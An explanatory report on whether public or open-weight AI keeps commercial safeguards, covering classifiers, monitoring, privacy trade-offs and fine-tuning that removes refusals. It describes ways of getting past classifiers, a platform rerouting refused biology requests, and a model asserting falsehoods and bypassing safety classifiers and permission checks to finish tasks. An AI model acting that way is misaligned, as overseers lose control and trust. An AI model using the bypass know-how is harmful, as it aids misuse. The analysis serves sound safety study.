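# Would a public or open AI keep the safety restraints of commercial AI services?

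## The layers that restrain a commercial AI service

A commercial AI service such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that a company runs on its own servers. Customers use it over the internet, either on a chat page or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. The company trains some restraints into the model and adds others around it through separate programs, staff procedures and contract terms. "Guardrails" and "safeguards" are loose names for all of these restraints. Customers see only their combined effect, so they can easily assume that a restraint is part of the model when it actually comes from the service around it.

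The model itself is a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces from a given input. A large model has many billions of them. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, with or without whatever the company had put around it.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells one set of weights as two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations with beneficial projects in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the products differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos. A hospital research group using Mythos and a member of the public using Fable may therefore get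 different answers from the same weights.

### From training data to terms of use

The earliest restraint is the choice of training data. A model picks up most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from a collection of trillions of word fragments. Developers can leave material out of this collection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking websites with much adult or toxic content as common but not standardised. Some developers also remove hazardous science so that the model never learns it.

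After this first stage, a model continues texts but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse them. Alignment training teaches it to do both. This is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Companies usually set out their aims for this training in a charter. Anthropic calls its charter a constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's equivalent as its "formal framework for model behavior". The model's refusals, manners and habits of honesty come from this stage. They are added to the model's abilities, and a developer can leave them out. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical report released with the model, mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which the company uses in testing.

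Once the model is running, the operator adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it can have a large effect. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, with the production filters switched off. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time. With the claude.ai system prompt, it did so 99.53% of the time, which cut failures from about one in 19 to about one in 210. Refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 0.34%. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that the company's graders judged appropriate throughout rose from 60% to 94%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the margins of error on the long conversations are wide, but results improved in most of the areas tested. Businesses that use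 the model through the API do not get the claude.ai prompt, and Anthropic advises them to write comparable instructions of their own.

Safety classifiers are separate models that check requests or answers and block some of them. For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 uses two in sequence. The first, a small probe, reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to hacking. The second, a language model, examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. On most of Anthropic's products, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. When Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards to err on the side of blocking and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

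A test with the web browser Firefox shows how much depends on this layer. With safeguards off, the weights behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic considers Fable 5.1 with the classifiers on hardly more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired on every hacking test the company ran. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours trying to get round them and obtained no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers did get one by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps.

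Other checks happen after the AI has answered. The operator can search past conversations for patterns of abuse, investigate, limit a customer's use and close the account. This requires records, and Fable 5 came with a rule that Anthropic keep customers' data for 30 days, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the discussion forum LessWrong. Knowing who the customers are also helps, and the application process for Mythos provides that information.

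The last layer is the terms of use. Anthropic's usage policy lists prohibited uses and sets conditions for high-risk ones. Only adults may use claude.ai, and businesses that serve minors must add safeguards. The terms can't prevent anyone from typing a request, so they depend on monitoring to detect breaches and on the company's power to end the service.

### Four kinds of restraint

A company uses these layers for quite different purposes. Much confusion about "AI without guardrails" comes from treating those purposes as one.

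Misuse safeguards keep the model from helping people do serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Content rules cover lawful material that the operator does not want to produce, such as sexual fiction or insults. Even-handedness rules govern how the model treats contested moral and political questions. Conduct rules say that the model should not lie or undermine the people who supervise it, whatever the user asks.

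OpenAI draws part of this distinction. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which presents an edition the company has since revised, puts the reasons for refusing a request in their own chapter and covers debate on difficult subjects under a separate commitment to "intellectual freedom".

The difference between misuse safeguards and content rules is clearest when a single request raises both concerns. Anthropic describes a test in which a user wanted a scene for a novel about a deceptive phone call that gives voters false information about polling places. The model helped with the scene but withheld the script of the call because it would work just as well outside the novel. Withholding the script was a misuse safeguard, whereas a content rule would have restricted the scene itself.

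Conduct rules get the least attention in arguments about censorship, although they matter to users who never ask for anything objectionable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to assert something false when the falsehood seemed to do little harm. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored internally, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper programs with those checks disabled, to finish its task. Someone who wants a model that writes erotica has no reason to want one that asserts falsehoods or bypasses safety checks more often.

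### Public and open are different properties

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developer also publishes the training data, code and methods. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models called "open source" are only open-weight. The paper, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, treats openness as a matter of degree, depending on which components a developer releases and under what licence.

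Publicly run AI is a matter of who is in charge. The term covers a model or service that a government, a public university or a publicly accountable non-profit builds or operates. It implies nothing about whether outsiders can download anything. Ownership and access vary independently, and that gives four cases:

- A commercial hosted service, such as Claude Fable. A company runs the model and keeps the weights.
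- A commercial open-weight release, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A company trains the model and lets anyone have the weights.
- A public service, for example an assistant that a ministry runs on its own servers for its staff or for citizens.
- A public model released as weights, such as Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built and published.

Public, open and commercial AI can overlap. A ministry can run a commercial open-weight model on its own machines, and a company can sell access to a model that it also gives away. In both cases, any filters the operator installs apply to people who use the hosted version, but not to people who download the model files.

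Whether a model is hosted or published matters more for its restraints than whether a company or a state provides it, because publication cannot be undone. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but people could keep using the copies they already had.

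A provider can tighten or loosen the restraints on a hosted service within weeks. After a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards led the United States to impose export controls, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July 2026 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In August, Anthropic loosened a different filter to reduce false alarms, cutting Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, but still barred virology and toxicology work that could be used for weapons, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

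Where each layer sits determines what a person who downloads a model receives.

| Layer | Where it sits | What happens when someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | In the weights, as knowledge the model has or lacks | It travels. The new holder can supply missing knowledge through documents or further training |
| Alignment training | In the weights, as trained habits | It travels, but the new holder can weaken or remove it by fine-tuning |
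| System prompt | On the operator's server | It stays behind. The new holder writes another or none |
| Safety classifiers | On the operator's server | They stay behind. Even if the developer publishes them too, the new holder can leave them off |
| Monitoring and account bans | On the operator's server and with its staff | They stay behind. The developer cannot see the use and has no account to close |
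| Terms of use | In a contract with the user | A licence can accompany the files, but the developer has no service to withdraw |

### Three requests in four settings

Suppose a user asks for a working attack on the control software of a water utility. In the commercial hosted service, filtering the training data probably offers little protection, because defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. The model's trained refusal is the first obstacle. If clever wording gets past it, the classifiers can divert the request to a weaker model, and monitoring may later lead the provider to close the user's account. A public service can have all these layers, but the public body has to build or buy the ones outside the weights. The commercial open-weight release keeps only the refusal and any gaps in the model's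 knowledge, and a skilled user can train the refusal away. Less skilled users don't have to do this themselves because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one capable team can remove a model's refusals and republish it for everyone else. The same is true of the public model released as weights, even though a university made it. For the largest models, the cost of the machines needed to run and retrain them does limit the danger.

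The second user wants an explicit love story about two adults. The blocking classifiers Anthropic describes for Fable target fields like cybersecurity and biology, so in a service built this way the answer would depend on training, the system prompt and the usage policy. Another company could decide differently without making its model more dangerous. A public service faces the same choice but has other considerations. A ministry may not want to provide erotica on an office tool, and a public library might view the question differently. People who download weights, commercial or public, decide for themselves. The model may write such stories poorly if its developer kept adult websites out of the training data, but they can fine-tune it on fiction they choose.

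A third user asks for the most persuasive case for cutting immigration. Training has the most influence on the answer, and the system prompt adds to it; the one on claude.ai has a clause on treating viewpoints even-handedly. Classifiers and account bans play little part. Anthropic tests for balance with 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposite sides on 150 topics, and checks whether both sides get answers of similar depth and quality. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, against 94.9% for Mythos 5, though a Claude model did the grading, so these scores call for some caution. The model tested this way is close to what a downloader would receive if Anthropic ever published the weights, and by this measure it would keep nearly all of its balance. The new holder could remove that balance, as a political party might by fine-tuning the model to argue for one side. In a public service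 the operator is the state or a body answerable to it, so whoever writes the system prompt decides how a public institution speaks about politics.

Each restraint then raises three questions. The first is whether it can technically carry over, given where it sits and who holds the weights. The second is whether a public operator, or a person with a downloaded copy, would keep it when the law, the expense and their own wishes may conflict. The third is whether they should keep it, and the answer may well differ between a filter against weapons and a rule against love scenes.

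## Filters, monitoring and account rules in a publicly run service

The operator of an AI service controls its filters, records and account rules, so a public body that hosts a model can use them just as a company can, whatever values the developer trained into the model. Whether it does depends on funding, skilled staff and how closely it is willing to monitor the people it serves.

### How a safety classifier decides what to block

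A safety classifier scores how likely a conversation is to be harmful, and the service blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's earlier classifiers worked in pairs, with one reading only the user's request and the other only the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past both. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the question.

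Anthropic then tried a single classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it, with the question in view. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the classifier needed 50% more computing. The company cut the cost with the two-stage design that Fable 5.1 also uses for cybersecurity, in which a small probe screens everything and a language model examines only what the probe flags. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

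p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of numbers from inside the model, W and b are values that the probe learns in training, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute ψ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe flags an exchange, the system uses a weighted average of the probe's score and the second classifier's to decide whether to block it. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier.

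A developer sets the threshold by running the classifier over ordinary conversations and adjusting it until it flags an acceptable share of them. Cunningham and colleagues often aimed to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests. No setting is technically correct, so a public operator has to decide how many harmless requests it will turn away.

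The computing needed for this protection has fallen quickly. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the first version, the filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The newest version needs 3.5% of the computing that the previous classifiers did. If the previous classifiers still added about a quarter to the computing needed to run the model, the new ones would add less than 1%. Anthropic tried the newest version on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

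The fall in false alarms is smaller than it looks. The 0.38 figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and a later version of the old system that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison refused only 0.073%. The gain in security seems better supported. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the new system, and no single trick got detailed answers to all eight test questions. However, all the authors work at Anthropic, and the new system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

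A public operator with an open-weight model could build the same kind of probe, because it can read the numbers inside the model. An operator that rents access to a closed model usually can't, and has to pay for a separate classifier. In both cases, the computing may cost less than the people needed to write the rules, produce training examples and spend hundreds of hours trying to break the result.

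### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. It would then block about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one. The 95% figure is an assumption, because Cunningham and colleagues don't publish a detection rate for ordinary traffic. Their best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed in a set of roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges, but those exchanges came from testers and may not resemble what real users send.

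If 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful, the classifier stops 95 of them. It also blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, which is about 5,000, or about 53 for each harmful request it stops.

A filter blocks f(1 − p) / (d × p) harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, where p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Changing p, d and f one at a time shows how much each affects the result.

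| Harmful requests | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests stopped, per 10 million | Harmless requests blocked, per 10 million | Harmless blocked for each harmful stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 53 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.05% | 50 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.38% | 95 | 38,000 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 5,000 | 526 |
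| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 9,500 | 4,995 | 0.5 |

The rarity of harmful requests has the largest effect. A government chatbot for passport and tax questions probably receives proportionally fewer requests for help with weapons than Claude does, so the same classifier would block more harmless people there for every attacker it stopped.

If every request came from a different person, the filter would block about one harmless user in 2,000. But the blocks do not fall evenly. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biology student could run into the filter regularly while most people never notice it. The purpose of the filter matters too. Interrupting fifty-three conversations may be acceptable to stop one person who wants a biological weapon, but the same ratio would be hard to justify for a filter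 against love scenes.

### What records and bans add

A user can try again after a classifier blocks a request. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An operator that closed the account after three blocked attempts would reduce that chance to 14%, provided the user could not open another account. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true odds are probably worse for the operator.

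Records also help investigators find harm that no single conversation shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks, they talked to at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and investigators could see the fraud only by looking at the whole operation.

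Anthropic published these findings on 10 September 2026, and the biological cases drew the most attention. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. In Anthropic's account of the five cases, blocking played a smaller role than the CBS report suggests.

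The clearest success began in May 2026, when a biology classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's staff investigated further because the application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute.

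One platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. It sent its traffic through the United States and used a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which Anthropic does not keep the content of conversations. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and its customers continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data. Claude itself wrote much of the code for diverting biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

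In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. All of this work took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models block it. Anthropic judges that the two models helped mainly with clerical tasks. Classifiers blocked little in the remaining cases. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Anthropic says its classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from obtaining known weapons.

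Outsiders can't easily check this account because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* attributes this partly to the company's uncertainty about the scientists' aims, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that powerful models need a company to supervise them. But the account is more believable because it includes details that embarrass Anthropic, such as the operator's quick return and Claude's help with the workaround. Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone can't separate good from bad intent in advanced biology, and that a provider also needs retained data and some knowledge of its customers.

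### What three public services have in place

The Public AI Inference Utility is the closest thing to a public counterpart of ChatGPT. Metagov, an American non-profit, launched it in September 2025 to give people around the world access to Apertus, the Swiss public model. It runs on donated computing, which Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) puts at over 115,000 GPU hours across 20 clusters for the first month.

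Public AI's written rules are strict. Its *Terms and Privacy* limits the service to adults and prohibits malware, fraud, harassment, graphic sexual depictions, political campaigning and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The list does not include helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but it gives only examples, and a separate clause prohibits use in high-risk settings such as weapons. The operator may suspend or end any account for any reason.

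The same document describes no automated filter on requests or answers. If there is none, enforcement depends on the model's refusals and on staff noticing a problem. Staff can examine technical logs, which Public AI keeps for up to 90 days, and data on abuse, which it keeps for as long as it considers necessary. According to Public AI's *The Life of a Chat*, staff open conversations only to operate the service or to investigate security and legal issues. Chats that users delete disappear from active systems within 30 days unless a legal dispute requires the operator to keep them.

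Alpha Chat also runs on Apertus. The chatbot is operated by Current AI, an international partnership that began at the 2025 AI summit in Paris and aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI. The partners built the prototype in seven weeks, according to *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, published by EPFL, the Lausanne university that helped build Apertus. The chatbot does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. It shows which tools it is using, and users can delete all their data with one click.

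These features protect the user from the service, but EPFL's announcement doesn't mention any safeguards against users who might harm others, such as a classifier, a retention period for records of abuse or a rule for closing accounts. One-click deletion could remove the evidence an investigator would need, unless Current AI keeps a separate copy. EPFL, which trained the model, says it neither operates the chatbot nor manages its data, so it can't add these safeguards itself.

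GOV.UK Chat, an experimental assistant in the British government's app, has the most clearly documented filters of the three. It answers only from guidance on the GOV.UK website. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, part of the developers' documentation, describes input guardrails that check for attempts to break the system's restrictions or extract its hidden instructions. Output guardrails check for personal data, advice on illegal activity and political rhetoric, among other things. Each check is an additional call to a language model, which compares the text with a set of rules.

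*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes another component, a language model that classifies each message before the system answers, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question about government guidance, and then chooses from a fixed set of response types. Limiting the system to government guidance may protect the public as much as the guardrails do. Official guidance on topics such as parental leave is of little use for planning an attack, and a system that keeps to it has few opportunities to take sides in politics.

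The restrictions do not block all harmful output. *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a blog post about an earlier version, reports that the team's own testers got harmful output from the system and that the team strengthened the guardrails in response. The team considered ordinary users highly unlikely to see such output, because producing it takes deliberate effort.

GOV.UK Chat uses Anthropic's Claude, but the Government Digital Service, which manages the chatbot, runs the model in Amazon cloud accounts that it controls. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, Anthropic has no access to the questions. The government therefore gets the refusals trained into Claude, but its own staff, rather than Anthropic's investigators, must do any search for patterns of abuse. The *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* tell users that the service collects information about them and that the rules of the wider GOV.UK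 app also apply.

### Monitoring and the promise of privacy

Public services often promote themselves as more private than companies, but that promise conflicts with keeping the records that investigators rely on. Public AI has been inconsistent about who can see its users' data. Its terms allow it to give vetted academic researchers raw copies of its database, which may include usernames, email addresses and conversations, unless users object or delete their chats, but a Public AI user guide describes researcher access as opt-in. According to the terms, the service does not encrypt stored data and should not be used for anything sensitive.

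The chikungunya case is the best argument for keeping records. The classifier worked, but Anthropic learned little from a single blocked request about the platform behind it. Investigators learned most from accounts outside the zero-retention channel, where they could see what the developers were doing. A public service that kept no records would be more attractive to developers like these, and its operator might never detect them.

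However, a government differs from other providers because the body that stores people's questions may belong to the same state that decides their cases. People ask a public assistant about debt, illness, immigration status and trouble with the police. In the base-rate example, a reviewer who opened every blocked conversation would read about 53 harmless ones for each harmful one. During Anthropic's investigation, staff learned about scientists' unpublished research plans and confidential progress reports, though the company does not accuse those scientists of intending harm. Citizens might reasonably not want a ministry to see that much about them.

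Some operators avoid the problem by collecting very little. Dartmouth, an American college with its own chat service, says its technology department keeps no log of prompts beyond what a session technically requires. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the encrypted messenger Signal, went further and designed his chatbot, Confer, so that the host can't read conversations, according to Storyboard18's *Moxie Marlinspike launches privacy-first alternative to ChatGPT*.

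Much of the conflict concerns storage, because a classifier can check a conversation as it happens without keeping a copy. A public service could filter everything, store only the exchanges that its classifier flags, and delete those after a fixed period. At a flag rate of 0.05%, it would keep about one exchange in 2,000. But it would have missed the orthopoxvirus and toxin work, which Anthropic's classifier mostly let through.

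How much that loss matters depends on the model. For a chatbot that only explains government guidance, wider records would probably catch very little and expose a great many people. Apertus is well behind the best commercial models, and the bird flu case suggests that weak models give experts limited help, so storing only flagged material looks defensible for Apertus too. The case for keeping fuller records and checking users' identities would be much stronger if a public body offered a model that could do expert work in biology.

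### Guard models that anyone can use

A public operator can start from an existing safety classifier, because several companies publish such classifiers, called guard models, with downloadable weights. Meta's Llama Guard labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe and identifies the category of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text breaks it, so the operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the classifier.

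That flexibility suits public bodies. The Public AI Inference Utility could turn its list of prohibited uses into a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and publish it so that users can see what the filter looks for. A library and a health service could use the same guard model with different policies. The operator would still have to measure false alarms on its own traffic, since a threshold or policy that works for one group of users may work badly for another. It would also have to pay for the extra computing, though an inexpensive first check could reduce that cost, as it did for Anthropic.

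None of this restrains someone who does not want a filter, since anyone who downloads Apertus with a guard model can leave the guard off. Anthropic found a related problem when it investigated a researcher in China who was using Claude to build software for attacking air defences. The researcher had connected the software to another model, which ran on a private network. Anthropic banned the Claude accounts it could link to the work, but it could not filter, monitor or switch off the other model.

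## Whether trained refusals survive once anyone can change the model

A downloaded model runs without the operator's filters and records, so trained refusals become the main restraint on what it will do. The refusals keep working as long as nobody changes the weights, but anyone who has downloaded the model can change them. Nobody has yet found a way to train a refusal that a determined person with the weights cannot remove.

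### Why refusals are shallow

Alignment training mainly changes how a model responds and leaves most of its earlier knowledge in place. A model that has learned to decline when it recognises a request for help making a nerve agent may still have whatever chemistry it learned before that training.

At each step of fine-tuning, a program compares the model's predictions with a small batch of example texts, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Refusals come from this process, so more of it can undo them without teaching the model any chemistry. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) report in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that ordinary refusal training breaks down after a handful of steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that removing a few of the model's internal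 components can also undo refusals.

Some hosted models have the same weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The paper concludes that restricting downloads doesn't remove the vulnerability, because most companies let customers fine-tune their models. The vulnerability does remain, but a company can deal with it much better when it hosts the model. It can inspect the customer's examples, test the altered model and close the account, and the altered weights stay on its servers. These checks can fail, since a customer may disguise harmful training data, but the developer of a downloaded model can't make them at all.

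### How TamperBench tested 21 models

Researchers use "tampering" to mean any change to a model's weights or internal workings that weakens its safeguards, intentionally or not. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, covering 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks on their safeguards.

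The team applied nine kinds of modification to each model. Two used harmless training data, to imitate an accident. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful material. The last left the weights unchanged and altered the model's internal activations as it ran.

For each of the 189 pairings of a model and a modification, a program tried 40 variations and kept the one that made the model most harmful, for 7,560 trials in all. A variation counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a model that had scored 50% could fall no lower than 45%. Without this limit, the search would have favoured broken models, which may agree to every request but give little useful help. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the score of one model with 8 billion weights fell from 59% to 18%.

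The researchers measured harmfulness with an existing test called StrongREJECT. An automated grader scores the model's response to each harmful request from 0 to 1, with higher scores for responses that comply and are more specific and convincing. Refusals score close to 0.

Every model exceeded 0.74 under the modification that affected it most. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The best of the five defended versions, trained with a method called TAR, had a worst case 0.12 below the undefended Llama's. However, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format.

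Larger models seem no safer. In preliminary tests with fewer trials, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 with the same modification that brought the 8-billion-weight version to 0.83.

### What the score says about danger

A score of 0.86 means that the model mostly complies and that its answers look specific and convincing. It is not the percentage of harmful requests the model answers, or the percentage of its answers that would work. The grader does not test the answers, so a small model can score well with a convincing recipe that fails in the laboratory.

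Better writing alone can raise the score. After tampering, Llama models that had been trained to follow instructions scored higher than versions without that training, although the two groups refused about equally often. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference to better-written answers. One Mistral model scored 0.64 before any tampering, so weak safeguards in the original account for much of its final 0.90. The score also correlates only moderately with three other tests of harmfulness (0.54 to 0.71).

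TamperBench is therefore strong evidence that refusals don't last, but much weaker evidence about the damage that follows. To estimate the damage, a developer has to remove the safeguards and then test what the model can do in a dangerous field. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that developers of open-weight models do this comprehensively, and noted that Meta generally published no figures on dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. A public institution that publishes weights would need to do the same kind of testing, because refusal rates for the unaltered model don't show what an altered copy can do.

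### Losing safeguards by accident

A hospital might fine-tune an open-weight model on discharge letters, or a tax office on its own guidance, and weaken the model's refusals without intending to. Those texts contain no examples of refusing, and the adjustments that improve the model's letters can disrupt its earlier training to refuse. In TamperBench, two harmless forms of fine-tuning raised harmfulness with minimal loss of ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious modifications.

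This risk matters more to a public operator than to most people who download a model, because the operator wants to keep the refusals and may not notice that they have weakened. Unlike the original developer, the operator controls the fine-tuning, so it can mix examples of good refusals into the data, repair the model afterwards and repeat the safety tests before putting the new version into service.

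Defences that fail against determined attackers may still protect against careless changes to a model. Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker form of tampering, with short training and few harmful examples, which resembles carelessness more than malice. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the score after this tampering from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. The results vary too much between models for a buyer to judge a model's safety by which defence it uses. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain says that governments' assessment and procurement of models "must be more rigorous and grounded in evidence".

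Accidental loss could also make it hard to drop content rules while keeping misuse safeguards. Fine-tuning a model to write explicit fiction could weaken its refusals to help with weapons, even though the person training it may have no interest in them. TamperBench did not test this case, but its results with harmless data are a good reason to do so.

### How TAR trains a model to resist tampering

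TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is one of the most closely examined attempts to make a safeguard survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues used it mainly to suppress knowledge that could help with weapons, but they also tried it on refusals.

They begin with an ordinary safeguard. For weapons knowledge, it pushes the numbers inside the model towards random values whenever the model reads hazardous text, so that the model can no longer write sensibly about the subject. Fine-tuning easily undoes this on its own, so they then rehearse the attack:

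1. They take the current model and simulate an attacker fine-tuning it for up to 64 steps.
2. They measure how well the safeguard still works in the tampered version.
3. They estimate which change to the original weights would have left the tampered version safer.
4. They make that change, together with one that protects ordinary abilities, and start again.

For weapons knowledge they ran this cycle 750 times. It amounts to looking for the weights θ that minimise

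λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. L_TR measures how far the safeguard has failed in the tampered model, using the hazardous texts D_TR. L_retain measures the loss of ordinary ability, using the harmless texts D_retain. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

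The choice of L_TR makes a large difference. An earlier approach tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. The model learned to produce a large error in the first few steps, but the error then fell quickly and the attack succeeded. TAR instead rewards the tampered model for keeping its predictions of the next word fragment uncertain. In the simulations, this eventually kept the attacker's error high at every step.

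The term that preserves ordinary ability has two parts:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

L_LM is the model's usual error in predicting a harmless text x. The second part is a penalty that grows as the numbers inside the model, h, drift from those in θ₀, the version that had only the initial safeguard.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most 500 steps long. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. The table shows TAR's results from the corrected version of their paper next to those for LLMU, the earlier method that held up best on average.

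| Quiz subject | No defence | LLMU after tampering | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering | Score on other subjects, without TAR and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

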